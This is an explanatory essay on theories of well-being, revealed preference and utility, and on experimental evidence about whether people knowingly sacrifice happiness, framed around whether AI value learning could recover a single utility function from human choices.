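# Do choices that sacrifice well-being reveal a single utility function an AI could learn?

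## Well-being, preference and utility

Revealed preference means inferring what a person prefers from what they chose among the options open to them. Economists have used this method since the 1930s to study consumers, and AI researchers now use it to work out what goals a machine should pursue on people's behalf. Choices are hardest to interpret when they seem to leave the chooser worse off.

One person loses her share of a joint stake to a cheat, then pays £10 to make him lose £30, none of which goes to her. Another resolves on Sunday to stop smoking but lights a cigarette on Tuesday. A third promises to help a friend move house and is then invited to the seaside for the same day. She helps with the move, even though she expects she would enjoy the seaside more.

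An observer who sees only the acts can conclude little about what each person wants, beyond the fact that each took one option and passed up another. The avenger may have wanted the cheat to suffer, or may have hoped to teach him a lesson. The smoker may have changed his mind about stopping, or may have wanted to stop all along and failed. The promise-keeper may care about her friend, or may dread the guilt. Whether any of them gave up well-being also depends on what well-being is, which philosophers dispute.

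### Three accounts of well-being

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes this from moral value. A gift to charity may be morally good, but whether giving was good for the giver is still an open question. Well-being is also distinct from happiness as psychologists usually measure it, which is the contentment or life satisfaction that people report in questionnaires. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists, which is now the standard division.

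Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so whether each of the three people gained depends on their feelings. The avenger gained if the satisfaction of getting even outweighed the pleasure £10 would have bought her. The smoker gained if a few pleasant minutes outweighed the regret and perhaps illness that followed. The promise-keeper lost out unless guilt would have spoiled the seaside. This view does not imply psychological hedonism, the separate thesis that people always pursue their own pleasure. If that thesis were true, nobody could knowingly choose the less pleasant option.

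The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give its users any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they believed it was real. People who would refuse to use it seem to think that a life can go badly while feeling wonderful. Hedonists can answer that this intuition is useful because people get more pleasure when they pursue real activities for their own sake.

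Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. In the simplest version, only current desires matter, so all three people are better off for their choices, since each did what they most wanted at that moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a boy, furious that his mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub, wants to shoot himself to get back at her. He would plainly be better off not doing it.

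Most desire theorists therefore look at the whole life, which makes the smoker a difficult case. Parfit imagines a drug that brings no pleasure but leaves its user each morning with a very strong desire for another injection, which is always available. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unmet. If well-being were the sum of fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, then making someone an addict would benefit them, because it would add one strong, fulfilled desire every day. Parfit finds that implausible and prefers to count only "global" desires, which concern one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. Adding up desires implies that each cigarette improves the smoker's life a little, whereas counting only global desires gives weight to his resolution to stop, which Tuesday's cigarette goes against.

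Parfit also doubts that desires about other people's lives should count toward well-being. Someone who wishes a sick stranger well and never hears of him again is no better off when the stranger recovers. If such desires don't count, the avenger gains nothing from the cheat's loss itself, though she might gain from being a person who stands up to cheats. The promise-keeper's wish to keep her word is about her own life, so it counts, and she may have gained on balance.

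Objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes moral goodness, rational activity and knowledge among the goods, and being deceived and enjoying sadistic pleasure among the bad things. On this view, the promise-keeper may gain more well-being from keeping her word than from a day at the sea. If the avenger enjoyed the cheat's pain, that pleasure makes her life worse, whereas a hedonist would count it as a benefit. The smoker acted against his own considered judgement, which is hard to describe as rational activity. Critics find such lists elitist because a list can credit people with goods they neither enjoy nor want.

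A choice can therefore reduce someone's happiness without reducing their well-being. Experiments that record how happy people are, or expect to be, provide direct evidence about sacrifices of happiness, but they provide evidence about sacrifices of well-being only for those who accept something close to hedonism.

### Preference orderings and utility functions

Economists mostly avoided this dispute. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so they came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, and choices as evidence of those preferences. This approach required preferences to have a definite structure.

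A preference ordering is a ranking of options that has two properties. The notation x ≽ y means that a person prefers x to y or is indifferent between them.

- **Completeness:** for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Real people's preferences may be incomplete or intransitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry mentions someone who cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend, and so has an incomplete ranking. It also describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, she will pay 10 cents to swap it for C, another 10 to swap C for B, and another 10 to swap B for A. She ends up with the stamp she started with and 30 cents poorer. Many economists take this "money pump" to show that rationality requires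 transitive preferences, although the argument assumes that she considers each trade on its own and always thinks the swap is worth a fee.

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a higher number means more preferred. Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, compares it to writing options on lined paper, with the preferred ones higher up, and then numbering the rows. Any numbers will do if they rise with the rows. Suppose the promise-keeper ranks helping her friend above the seaside, and the seaside above staying at home:

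| Option | u | u³ | Another numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the move | 3 | 27 | 100 |
| Go to the seaside | 2 | 8 | 99 |
| Stay at home | 1 | 1 | −5 |

All three columns represent the same ordering because, for any strictly increasing function f, f(u(x)) is greater than f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). The sizes of the gaps between the numbers have no meaning. The two gaps are equal in the first column, while the upper gap is much larger than the lower one in the second column and tiny in the third. The top number also doesn't mean that helping feels best, since she expects to be happier at the seaside.

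Choices under risk restrict the numbers further. Suppose she can choose between the seaside for certain and a lottery in which she helps her friend with probability p and otherwise stays at home, and she is indifferent when p is 0.8. Let helping have a utility of 1 and staying at home a utility of 0. If a lottery's utility must equal the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, the seaside must have a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Cubing the numbers no longer works, because it would give the seaside 0.512 and leave the lottery at 0.8, as if she preferred the lottery.

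John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over lotteries obey a few axioms has a utility function of this kind. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so we can replace u with au + b, for any positive a, just as we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ratios of utility differences stay the same under this change, so they are now meaningful. For the promise-keeper, the difference in utility between home and the seaside is four times the difference between the seaside and helping.

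The philosopher John Broome argues in *Lessons from economics* that nothing in the theorem justifies reading those gaps as amounts of well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. One unit of well-being for certain then has utility 1, while an even chance of two units or none has an expected utility of about 0.71, so she takes the sure thing. Her caution about her own good seems reasonable. An observer who mistook her utility for her well-being would conclude that the second unit did her only about 0.41 times as much good as the first, when by assumption the two do her equal good. Some economists, including John Harsanyi, did take these utilities to measure how much things matter to people. Broome thinks Harsanyi's stated argument rests on the word "utility", though he allows that a better theoretical defence exists.

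Choices alone do not reveal even how a person ranks the options. In Hausman's example, Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, so taken strictly, his choice implies that he preferred death to eloping. An observer also needs to know what he believed to infer his preferences correctly.

### Experienced utility and decision utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a decision, and researchers infer it from choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels. They give the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He gasps at each shock but forgets it by the next morning, so he has no preference between the toasters. They have equal decision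 utility for him but very different experienced utility.

People with ordinary memories can show a similar gap. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 participants put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter let the water warm by one degree. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one. Most could say correctly which trial had lasted longer, and interviews gave no sign that they wanted to endure more pain. The researchers favour the explanation that people judged each trial by its worst moment and its end, and the longer trial ended less painfully.

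These participants relied on a memory that misrepresented the experience, rather than knowingly trading comfort for something they valued more. In this they differ from the promise-keeper, but a record of only choices and feelings would show both taking the option that felt worse. The experiment covered short, passive, wholly unpleasant episodes, so we cannot infer from it how often larger decisions go wrong this way. It does show that "people choose what feels best" is an empirical claim that is sometimes false.

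Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces how the meaning of the word changed. In plain English it means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to a thing's tendency to produce benefit or happiness, and later economists used it for a person's own good. Modern theory also uses it for the number that represents a preference. In this last sense, anyone who has an orderly ranking and acts on it maximises utility by definition. Someone who takes "utility" to mean a person's own good will then conclude, without evidence about their lives, that people always do what is best for them. Broome advises against using the word for well-being at all.

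### Knowing sacrifice, one ordering, recoverability

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want or value, instead of giving it a fixed goal. This would be simpler if each person had one utility function, because every choice, such as paying a fine, smoking a cigarette or keeping a promise, would then be evidence about that function.

Much technical work proceeds roughly as if this were true. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 82 percent used preferences as a proxy for values, 87 percent used utility maximisation in some form, and 79 percent never defined or described values. They found the papers by following citations to four influential works, most of them about training AI systems from human feedback, which itself involves maximisation. The figures therefore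 describe that line of research better than the whole field.

Whether the assumption holds for choices like those of the avenger, the smoker and the promise-keeper comes down to three questions:

1. Do people make such choices knowingly, expecting to be less happy?
2. Do the choices fit one preference ordering?
3. Could a learning system recover a single objective from them?

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked people both what they would choose and which option would make them happier, and found that the answers usually agree but differ systematically. Economists test whether choices fit a single ordering by checking choices from budgets against a consistency condition, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a numerical goal from observed behaviour, and its theory addresses whether that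 goal can be recovered.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The promise-keeper could always put her word above her own enjoyment, as long as keeping it cost no more than some fixed sum. A utility function would then fit her choices, even though she knowingly gave up happiness. The stamp collector might expect each swap to make her happier. She would not knowingly sacrifice anything, yet no utility function would fit her choices.

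Consistent choices do not guarantee that an observer can recover a person's utility function either. Suppose one owner of the faulty toaster forgets the shocks, while another remembers them and does not mind. Both are indifferent between the toasters every morning, so their choices fit the same ordering, and an observer could not tell from those choices which owner wants the toaster repaired. Conversely, inconsistent choices do not rule out recovery. On Sunday the smoker ranks abstaining above smoking, and on Tuesday he acts on the opposite ranking, so one fixed ordering of those two options cannot fit both days. But an observer who already knew how strongly cravings distort his choices could correct for them and might still find a single goal.

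## Do people knowingly choose less happiness?

Psychological hedonists hold that people always pursue their own happiness and want everything else only as a means to it. If they are right, nobody could act like the promise-keeper, who helps her friend move although she expects to be happier at the seaside. Someone who helps might still end up less happy, because hedonism is a claim about motives, and people can misjudge what will make them happy.

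### Butler and Hume on desire

The claim seems plausible partly because people usually feel some satisfaction when they get what they want. Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, argued in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) that people can feel this satisfaction only if they already desire something other than the satisfaction itself. Eating pleases a hungry person and swallowing a stone does not, because hunger is a desire for food. Similarly, someone who pays to punish a cheat can get satisfaction from his loss only if she already wanted him to lose.

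Butler accepted that people also have a general desire for their own happiness, which he called self-love. He thought most people had too little of it, since they sacrifice their known interests every day to love, hatred or a passing whim.

David Hume took up the argument in "Of Self-Love", an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He wrote that hunger aims at food, and that the pleasure of eating can become the object of a further desire only after eating has proved pleasant. He also gave the example of vengeance, which can make people "knowingly neglect every consideration of ease, interest, or safety". Hume thought that anyone who accepts that hatred can do this has no reason to deny that friendship and benevolence can too.

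The argument from satisfaction proves less than Butler wanted. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out in *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992) that a hedonist can accept every step. A person wants pleasure and believes that food will provide it, so they want food, eat it and are pleased. The desire for food comes before the pleasure, but the person wants food only as a means to pleasure. Butler shows that people want things other than pleasure, but not that they want them for their own sake. Settling that requires evidence about what people do when they don't expect those things to bring them pleasure.

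### When "she must have enjoyed it" is testable

A hedonist might say that the promise-keeper must have enjoyed helping, or she would have gone to the seaside. If this means she felt good that day, we can ask her, and she might say she was miserable. If the hedonist replies that her choice proves she really enjoyed it, no observation could count against the claim. "What she enjoyed most" would then just mean "what she chose", and the theory would no longer predict how anyone feels.

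Hedonism is about what she expected when she chose, so a fair test has to record that expectation separately from the choice. Her mood afterwards is not quite the right test either, because a bad afternoon could simply mean she forecast badly, as people did in Kevin Carlsmith's experiment, where revenge made them feel worse than they had expected. If she says the seaside would make her happier and helps anyway, the hedonist has to explain her answer away. He might suggest she wanted to avoid a pang of guilt in the next few minutes, but a researcher can ask her about that too.

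### Overvold's problem

A similar trick with definitions can make it impossible to sacrifice well-being. Mark Overvold set out the problem in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* (1980). He held that a person sacrifices herself only if she acts voluntarily, expects to lose by it, and could have done something else that would have been better for her. Now suppose that her well-being consists in getting whatever she most prefers, all things considered. The trouble follows in three steps:

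1. When she acts voluntarily and knows the facts, she does what she most prefers.
2. By definition, what she most prefers is what is best for her.
3. So nothing else she could have done would have been better for her, and she has sacrificed nothing.

The desire theory of well-being implies that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends has done the best he could for himself. Overvold's solution was to count only desires for states of affairs that essentially involve the person, much as Parfit counts only desires about one's own life.

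Chris Heathwood replied in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011) that a desire theory can allow for self-sacrifice without excluding any desires. It only has to measure a person's well-being by the total satisfaction of all her desires over her life, instead of by her overall preference when she chooses. Suppose a woman turns down a job abroad to care for her father. Her strongest desire is to care for him, with a strength of 10, but the job would have satisfied later desires with a combined strength of 25. She does what she most wants, knowing that it will leave her worse off over her life.

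This answers Overvold, but it brings back the problem of Parfit's addict, whose daily injections also add up to a large total of satisfied desire. Sacrifices of happiness don't raise this problem, because researchers can ask people about happiness without assuming that happiness is whatever they prefer.

### Thirteen choices

When someone picks the option that seems to make her less happy, there are at least three possible explanations. She may have knowingly sacrificed happiness. She may have overestimated how happy the option would make her. Or the mismatch may be an artefact of how researchers asked their questions.

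Benjamin and colleagues wrote 13 hypothetical choices and presented between one and ten of them to each of 2,699 people. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 633 students at Cornell University, and a representative sample of 1,000 American adults reached by telephone. One scenario offered two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed about six. Most respondents predicted both which job would make them happier and which they would choose.

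A wrong forecast cannot explain a mismatch between these answers, because someone who overestimates how much joy $60,000 will bring should name the higher-paid job both times. The design can therefore detect knowing sacrifices, but not whether anyone's forecast was right.

The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time, so predicted happiness was a good guide to choice. When they differed, they tended to differ in particular directions. In Denver, 12 percent of respondents expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, while 1 percent did the reverse. The figures were 7 and 1 percent in the telephone survey, and 23 and 1 percent among the students. If people had a single ranking in mind and made mistakes equally often on both questions, mismatches should have been about equally common in both directions.

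A constant difference in difficulty between the choice and happiness questions cannot explain the Denver results. If one question were consistently harder, more errors would pull its answers towards an even split. But the choice answers were closer to even in some scenarios, and the happiness answers were closer in others.

As a control, the researchers also asked about a choice between a free sliced apple and a free sliced orange, where little but enjoyment was at stake. Among students who expected one fruit to make them happier, the choice differed from the happiness prediction in only 5 percent of answers, 3 percent in one direction and 2 percent in the other.

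The largest imbalance appeared when students chose between two summer internships, one interesting but useless for their careers, the other probably boring but helpful for getting a job. Thirty-five percent chose the career internship although they expected the interesting one to make them happier, and 3 percent did the opposite.

A hedonist could say that these students were thinking of their happiness in later life, or of the relief of having made a sensible decision. Benjamin and colleagues asked some students about their happiness with life as a whole and others about their happiness in the few minutes immediately after choosing. Across the ten student scenarios, choice and happiness were mismatched 22 percent of the time in both versions. Neither long-run happiness nor immediate relief, as students reported them, fully accounted for their choices.

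People sometimes gave up happiness for something that wasn't admirable. Benjamin and colleagues asked Denver patients to imagine driving to see their favourite musician and being the only witness when a truck hits a parked car and leaves. If they call the police, waiting to give testimony could make them miss the whole concert. Twelve percent chose the concert although they expected to be happier if they called the police, compared with 7 percent who called the police although they expected to be happier at the concert.

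When students had promised to attend a friend's birthday dinner and then won front-row concert tickets, 15 percent chose the dinner while expecting to be happier at the concert, and 7 percent chose the concert while expecting to be happier at the dinner. The 15 percent look like people keeping a promise, or showing what Amartya Sen calls commitment, which is acting on a reason other than one's own expected welfare. The 7 percent look more like people giving in to temptation.

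Choices and predicted happiness differed most consistently over money. In all seven scenarios that set money or income against something else, such as friends, free time or a shorter commute, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting which option would make them happier.

To find out what else mattered, the researchers had students compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in choices within scenarios, and adding the other aspects raised this to 41 percent. Each one-point rise in predicted happiness, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a 0.46-point rise on the six-point choice scale. The figure was 0.12 for a sense of purpose and 0.08 each for family happiness and control over one's life. The other aspects mattered more for the internships, where they raised the share explained from 24 to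 37 percent. So students may pursue happiness quite closely when choosing a snack, but less closely when choosing a job.

### Asking different people

Asking one person both questions might create mismatches, because someone who has just said which internship she would choose may take the happiness question as an invitation to say something different. It might also hide real mismatches if she tries to be consistent. An earlier version of the study, *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010), compared the main results with those from separate groups, who had initially answered only one of the questions. The table gives results for students, in percent, excluding those who expected no difference in happiness.

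| Option A, over option B | Same people: chose A, expected B to be happier | Same people: chose B, expected A to be happier | Separate groups: expected A to be happier | Separate groups: chose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-paid job, over more sleep | 23 | 1 | 46 | 66 |
| Career internship, over interesting one | 35 | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Selective college, over sociable one | 22 | 3 | 84 | 71 |
| Saving the airfare, over family gathering | 12 | 5 | 14 | 26 |
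| Staying up with friends, over sleep | 17 | 6 | 74 | 82 |
| Friend's birthday dinner, over concert | 15 | 7 | 67 | 71 |
| Orange, over apple | 3 | 2 | 56 | 51 |

The result for sleep and income is well supported. Forty-six percent of one group expected to be happier with the higher-paid job, and 66 percent of the other group chose it, a gap that chance would rarely produce. In Denver, 34 percent of one group expected to be happier with that job, and 44 percent of a separate group chose it.

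The internship result does not hold up. Fewer students chose the career internship than expected it to make them happier, which reverses the earlier pattern, although this gap could be due to chance. The college result also reversed, by more than chance would easily explain. The 35 percent who seemed to give up happiness for their careers are therefore weak evidence that people knowingly sacrifice happiness, even though this is the study's most dramatic figure.

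Benjamin and colleagues emphasise that the average gap between choice and predicted happiness shrank only from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4 when different people answered the two questions. But that average includes the size of each gap regardless of its direction, so scenarios where the gap reversed still add to it, making the original pattern look more robust than it was.

Comparing separate groups can miss individual sacrifices that cancel out. If 10 percent of people gave up happiness for a promise and another 10 percent gave it up for a concert, the two groups' totals would match exactly. The small gap for the birthday dinner, 67 percent against 71, could therefore include many sacrifices in both directions. Detecting them requires asking the same person both questions, which may influence the answers.

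How often people choose less happiness also depends on the terms of the trade. In Denver, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to choose between work as an artist that paid $40,000 a year and left a lasting legacy, and better-paid work that left none. An answer mismatched if the person chose the option they did not expect to make them happier. When the better-paid work brought $42,000, 3 percent of answers mismatched, compared with 17 percent at $80,000. Twenty-four percent of respondents mismatched at one or more of the salaries they saw, so asking about only one salary misses people who would give up happiness at another.

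### What people want themselves to choose

Some mismatches may be failures of self-control. A student might expect to stay up late with friends while wishing she would go to bed. Benjamin and colleagues checked for this by also asking many respondents, "which would you want yourself to choose?"

The answer differed from the predicted choice 28 percent of the time. Predicted choice differed from predicted happiness less often, 15 percent of the time in the Denver surveys and 22 percent in the main student surveys. A record of people's choices can therefore be a poor guide to what they endorse, even when they choose what they expect to make them happiest.

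Lapses of self-control do not appear to explain all the sacrifices of happiness. When the researchers left out every case where people would not choose what they wanted themselves to choose, purpose, family and similar considerations still helped to predict choices. The weights on purpose and happiness both rose.

The researchers also asked the students about mismatches between what they chose and what they expected to make them happier. Seven percent said the mismatches were mistakes, and 23 percent thought they would regret them. Most students apparently stood by choosing something they expected to make them less happy, though their choices had no real consequences.

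### Real choices by medical students

*Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), by Benjamin and the same three co-authors, examines a decision with real consequences, the choice of a hospital residency. Most American medical graduates spend three to seven years in this training. Students rank the programmes that interviewed them, the programmes rank the students, and an algorithm matches the two. The algorithm is designed to give students almost no reason to misreport their preferences.

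The researchers surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools after they had submitted their programme rankings but before they learned the result. The students predicted, on a scale of 1 to 100, how happy they would feel on a typical day in each of their top four programmes. They also rated each programme on features such as its prestige and their likely social life there. The researchers then estimated how much weight each feature had in the submitted ranking and in a ranking by predicted happiness.

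| Feature | Weight in submitted ranking | Weight in happiness during residency | Weight in happiness over four periods of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Desirability for partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Future career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Suppose two programmes differ only in prestige, by 20 points out of 100. In the statistical model, the probability that a student ranks the more prestigious one higher is e^(w × 0.2) / (1 + e^(w × 0.2)), where w is the weight on prestige. When students ranked programmes by where they wanted to go, the weight was 2.5, which gives a probability of 62 percent. When they ranked them by how happy they expected to be, the weight was 0, which gives 50 percent, so prestige made no difference.

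A hedonist would naturally reply that the students were investing in later happiness. The researchers anticipated this and also asked the students how happy each of their top three programmes would make them in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and after retirement. They combined the four periods using the weights that best predicted the submitted rankings. This method favoured the hedonist's explanation, yet prestige still had a weight of only 0.3 in the combined happiness ranking. The result doesn't completely rule out the hedonist's reply, because many students scored different programmes identically for the distant future, which may have been too hard to predict.

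Benjamin and his co-authors compared programmes in pairs. In 52 percent of cases, students expected to be happier during the residency at the programme they had ranked higher. In 27 percent they expected to be equally happy at both, and in 21 percent they expected to be less happy at the one they preferred. The true disagreement between rankings and expected happiness may be larger, because students who had just committed to a ranking would, if anything, be tempted to justify it by predicting more happiness at their top choices.

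This is better evidence of knowing sacrifice than the hypothetical scenarios, because the students made real choices and rated each programme on its own screen instead of comparing two options directly. Only about 18 percent of the students invited completed the survey, so the exact figures may not apply to medical students generally. The survey also couldn't show whether the students' forecasts were wrong, because none of them had started work.

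*Medical residency match applicants undervalue factors that predict stress and burnout* followed two graduating classes at a Californian university into their residencies, and its title states the main finding. Follow-up can show that a choice led to stress, but not whether the applicant knowingly accepted that stress or failed to foresee it. The first study in *Using emotion to guide decisions* came closer to identifying motives by asking graduating students how much they had relied on forecasts of happiness and unhappiness when ranking programmes. Combining such answers with later reports of mood could help distinguish people who forecast badly from people who were aiming at something else.

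In *Would You Choose to Be Happy?* (2017), Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between described lives. One life might be high in happiness and low in health, for example, and the other the reverse. Most people chose the happier life, but considerable numbers preferred to be healthy. The descriptions stated how happy each life would be, so errors in predicting happiness cannot explain these answers. However, the choices were imaginary, and some respondents may not have believed that an unhealthy life could be so happy.

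### Sacrifice or mistake?

The psychologist Christopher Hsee's rival explanation for these mismatches is that people mistakenly give their feelings too little weight. *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency between Predicted Experience and Decision* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2003) found that people favour options with more economic value or better specifications more often when they decide than when they predict what they will enjoy. The paper calls this tendency lay rationalism, because people try to decide on solid, sensible grounds and don't count enjoyment among them.

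Hsee's best-known example comes from an earlier paper, *Value Seeking and Prediction-Decision Inconsistency* (1999). He offered people either a small chocolate shaped like a heart or a larger, more expensive one shaped like a cockroach. Most chose the cockroach, although fewer than half expected to enjoy it more. The larger chocolate doesn't seem to have served another goal, such as family or a sense of purpose, so the choice seems more likely to be a mistake than a considered sacrifice.

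Hsee, Rottenstreich and Stutzer (2012) distinguish this kind of error, in which people follow a salient rule that is unlikely to make them happy, from errors of prediction. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, describe one source of bad predictions. People usually compare options side by side but then live with only one, so a difference that seems large in the comparison may hardly matter afterwards. People also predict badly when their state changes. *Why don't we choose what makes us happy?* (2006), a blog post about a review by Hsee and Reid Hastie, mentions hunger, tiredness and sexual arousal as states that people fail to allow for.

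Such errors are unlikely to reverse the overall relationship between choice and happiness. As the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert point out in *Affective Forecasting*, life would be very difficult if people couldn't tell in advance which events would be pleasant. Errors of prediction also don't explain why people choose against their own predictions, but lay rationalism, the other of Hsee's two kinds of error, does.

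Lay rationalism and knowing sacrifice both lead people to say "I would be happier with B" but "I would choose A". Lay rationalism is compatible with psychological hedonism, because people still aim at happiness but follow a bad rule of thumb, such as "take the higher salary". Knowing sacrifice contradicts it, because people understand that A will make them less happy and choose it for something they care about more.

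The results for money fit Hsee's explanation well, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge, because salary is the sort of solid, countable advantage that a lay rationalist would overvalue. They also note that Hsee treats happiness as the standard of a good choice, so choosing less of it always counts as an error. If people care about other things too, the same choice may be a reasonable trade. Asking people whether they made a mistake doesn't settle the matter, since someone following a bad rule may sincerely defend it.

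Some of the evidence is harder to explain by a bad rule. In the residency study, a programme's desirability for the student's partner had a weight of 2.6 in the submitted ranking and only 0.5 in the ranking by predicted happiness. A student who moves to a less enjoyable hospital so that her partner can live somewhere better may know that she will be less happy and think her partner is worth it.

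## Paying for revenge

People who seek revenge often pay for it, and economists can measure how much. In a costly-punishment experiment, players invest money together. When one of them cheats, the others can give up some of their own earnings to reduce the cheat's, and nobody receives the money that either side loses.

The one-shot version comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. No two of their players met more than once, so nobody could punish to build a reputation or to get better treatment from the same person later. A player who cared only about money would never punish under these rules. Many players did, and cooperation flourished when they could punish and broke down when they couldn't.

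Punishers must therefore want something besides money. A punisher who pays £10 to make a cheat lose £30 might expect to feel better afterwards. Or she might want to deter him from cheating the next person, to see him get what he deserves, or to make him understand what he did. Her revenge could be a knowing sacrifice of happiness only if she wants something other than her own pleasure.

### A mistaken forecast

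In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert tested whether punishing a cheat feels as good as people expect. In each round of their game, four players had $1 each and chose how much to put in a common pot. The researchers added 40 percent and divided the total equally. If everyone put in a dollar, each player got back $1.40. If one player kept her dollar and the others put theirs in, everyone got $1.05 from the pot, so she finished with $2.05.

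Each student was really playing against a computer program. Two of the simulated players began by cooperating. The third sent a message urging everyone to cooperate, put in 50 cents, and defected in every later round. That player finished with $5.59, while the students finished with $2.51 on average.

The analysis covered 45 students, in three groups of 15. After the last round, the first group learned that they could pay to fine the other players anonymously. Every 5 cents they spent cost the target 15 cents. Fourteen of the 15 paid to punish the cheat. Average spending was $0.51, about a fifth of a typical student's earnings. The second group was not told about fines. The third group imagined having the chance to punish and predicted how they would feel.

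The researchers measured mood on a seven-point scale, where higher is better, and averaged ratings taken just after the game and ten minutes later. Study 3, a similar later experiment, also included students who saw another player punish the cheat.

| Group | Mood, study 1 | Mood, study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Could punish | 3.52 | 3.74 |
| Heard nothing about punishment | 4.79 | 4.58 |
| Forecast their mood after punishing | 4.53 | 4.43 |
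| Saw another player punish | – | 4.33 |

In both studies, students who could punish felt worse than those who never had the chance, and worse than the forecasters had predicted. Carlsmith and colleagues think this is because people keep thinking about someone they have punished. Just after the first game, the two groups were thinking about the cheat roughly equally. Ten minutes later, the punishers were thinking about her more, averaging 4.33 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.67 for the other group.

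The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. In the statistical analysis, continued thoughts of the cheat accounted for part of the effect on mood, but bad mood accounted equally well for part of the effect on thoughts. The punishers had also lost money, which could have lowered their mood by itself.

The students seem to have been wrong about how they would feel after doing nothing, as well as after taking revenge. In study 2, 98 students read a description of the game and predicted a mood of 2.36 if nobody punished the cheat and 4.33 if they punished her themselves. Actual players who heard nothing about punishment reported moods of 4.79 and 4.58. The comparison is rough because the 98 students only imagined playing, but it suggests that people expect an unpunished wrong to bother them far more than it does.

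These results therefore show people mispredicting their feelings, not knowingly sacrificing happiness. The medical students who ranked a prestigious hospital first, despite expecting to be less happy there, were giving up predicted happiness. But the punishers in study 1 all said, just after punishing, that they would have felt worse without the chance to do it. A psychological hedonist can easily explain why people pay for revenge if they wrongly expect it to make them feel better.

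With groups of 15, the true difference in mood in study 1 could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point to two points. Study 3 repeated the main result, but it was by the same researchers and had similarly small groups. Its punishers were also less sure that revenge had helped. When asked how they would feel if another player had done the punishing, they answered, on average, close to "about the same".

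Another limitation is that the students in the comparison group never knew they could punish, so unlike the avenger, they didn't have to decide whether to do it. Declining to punish might feel worse than never having the option. Only one student declined in study 1, so the experiment can't show whether the other 14 would have been happier if they had kept their money.

### Is revenge sweet?

*The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), a well-known brain-imaging study by de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues, seems to support the opposite view. Men in the study entrusted 10 units of money to a partner. The researchers quadrupled the sum, and the partner could return half of everything he then had or keep it all. When a partner kept it all, the man who had trusted him had one minute to decide whether to punish him, and the researchers scanned the truster's brain as he decided.

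All 14 men punished the partner when punishing was free, and 12 did when each unit they spent took two from the partner. When a random device had made the partner keep the money, only three punished, and only a little, so the men were mostly responding to the betrayal rather than the loss itself.

The caudate nucleus, a region involved in processing rewards, was more active when the men could really hurt a partner who had betrayed them than when they could only give him symbolic penalty points. Of the 11 men who imposed the maximum penalty when punishing was free, those with more caudate activity went on to spend more when punishing cost them money. Since all 11 had imposed the same free penalty, its size couldn't explain the differences in activity. The researchers concluded that the activity reflected how much satisfaction each man expected from punishing.

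People can expect revenge to satisfy them and then be disappointed. As Carlsmith and colleagues point out, the scans covered the minute before punishment, when forecasters in their own study also expected to feel good. The scans aren't clear evidence of pleasure either. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014), Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr note that the striatum, which includes the caudate, also responds to unpleasant outcomes and to distant rewards. The men might have been anticipating the social benefit of deterring a cheat.

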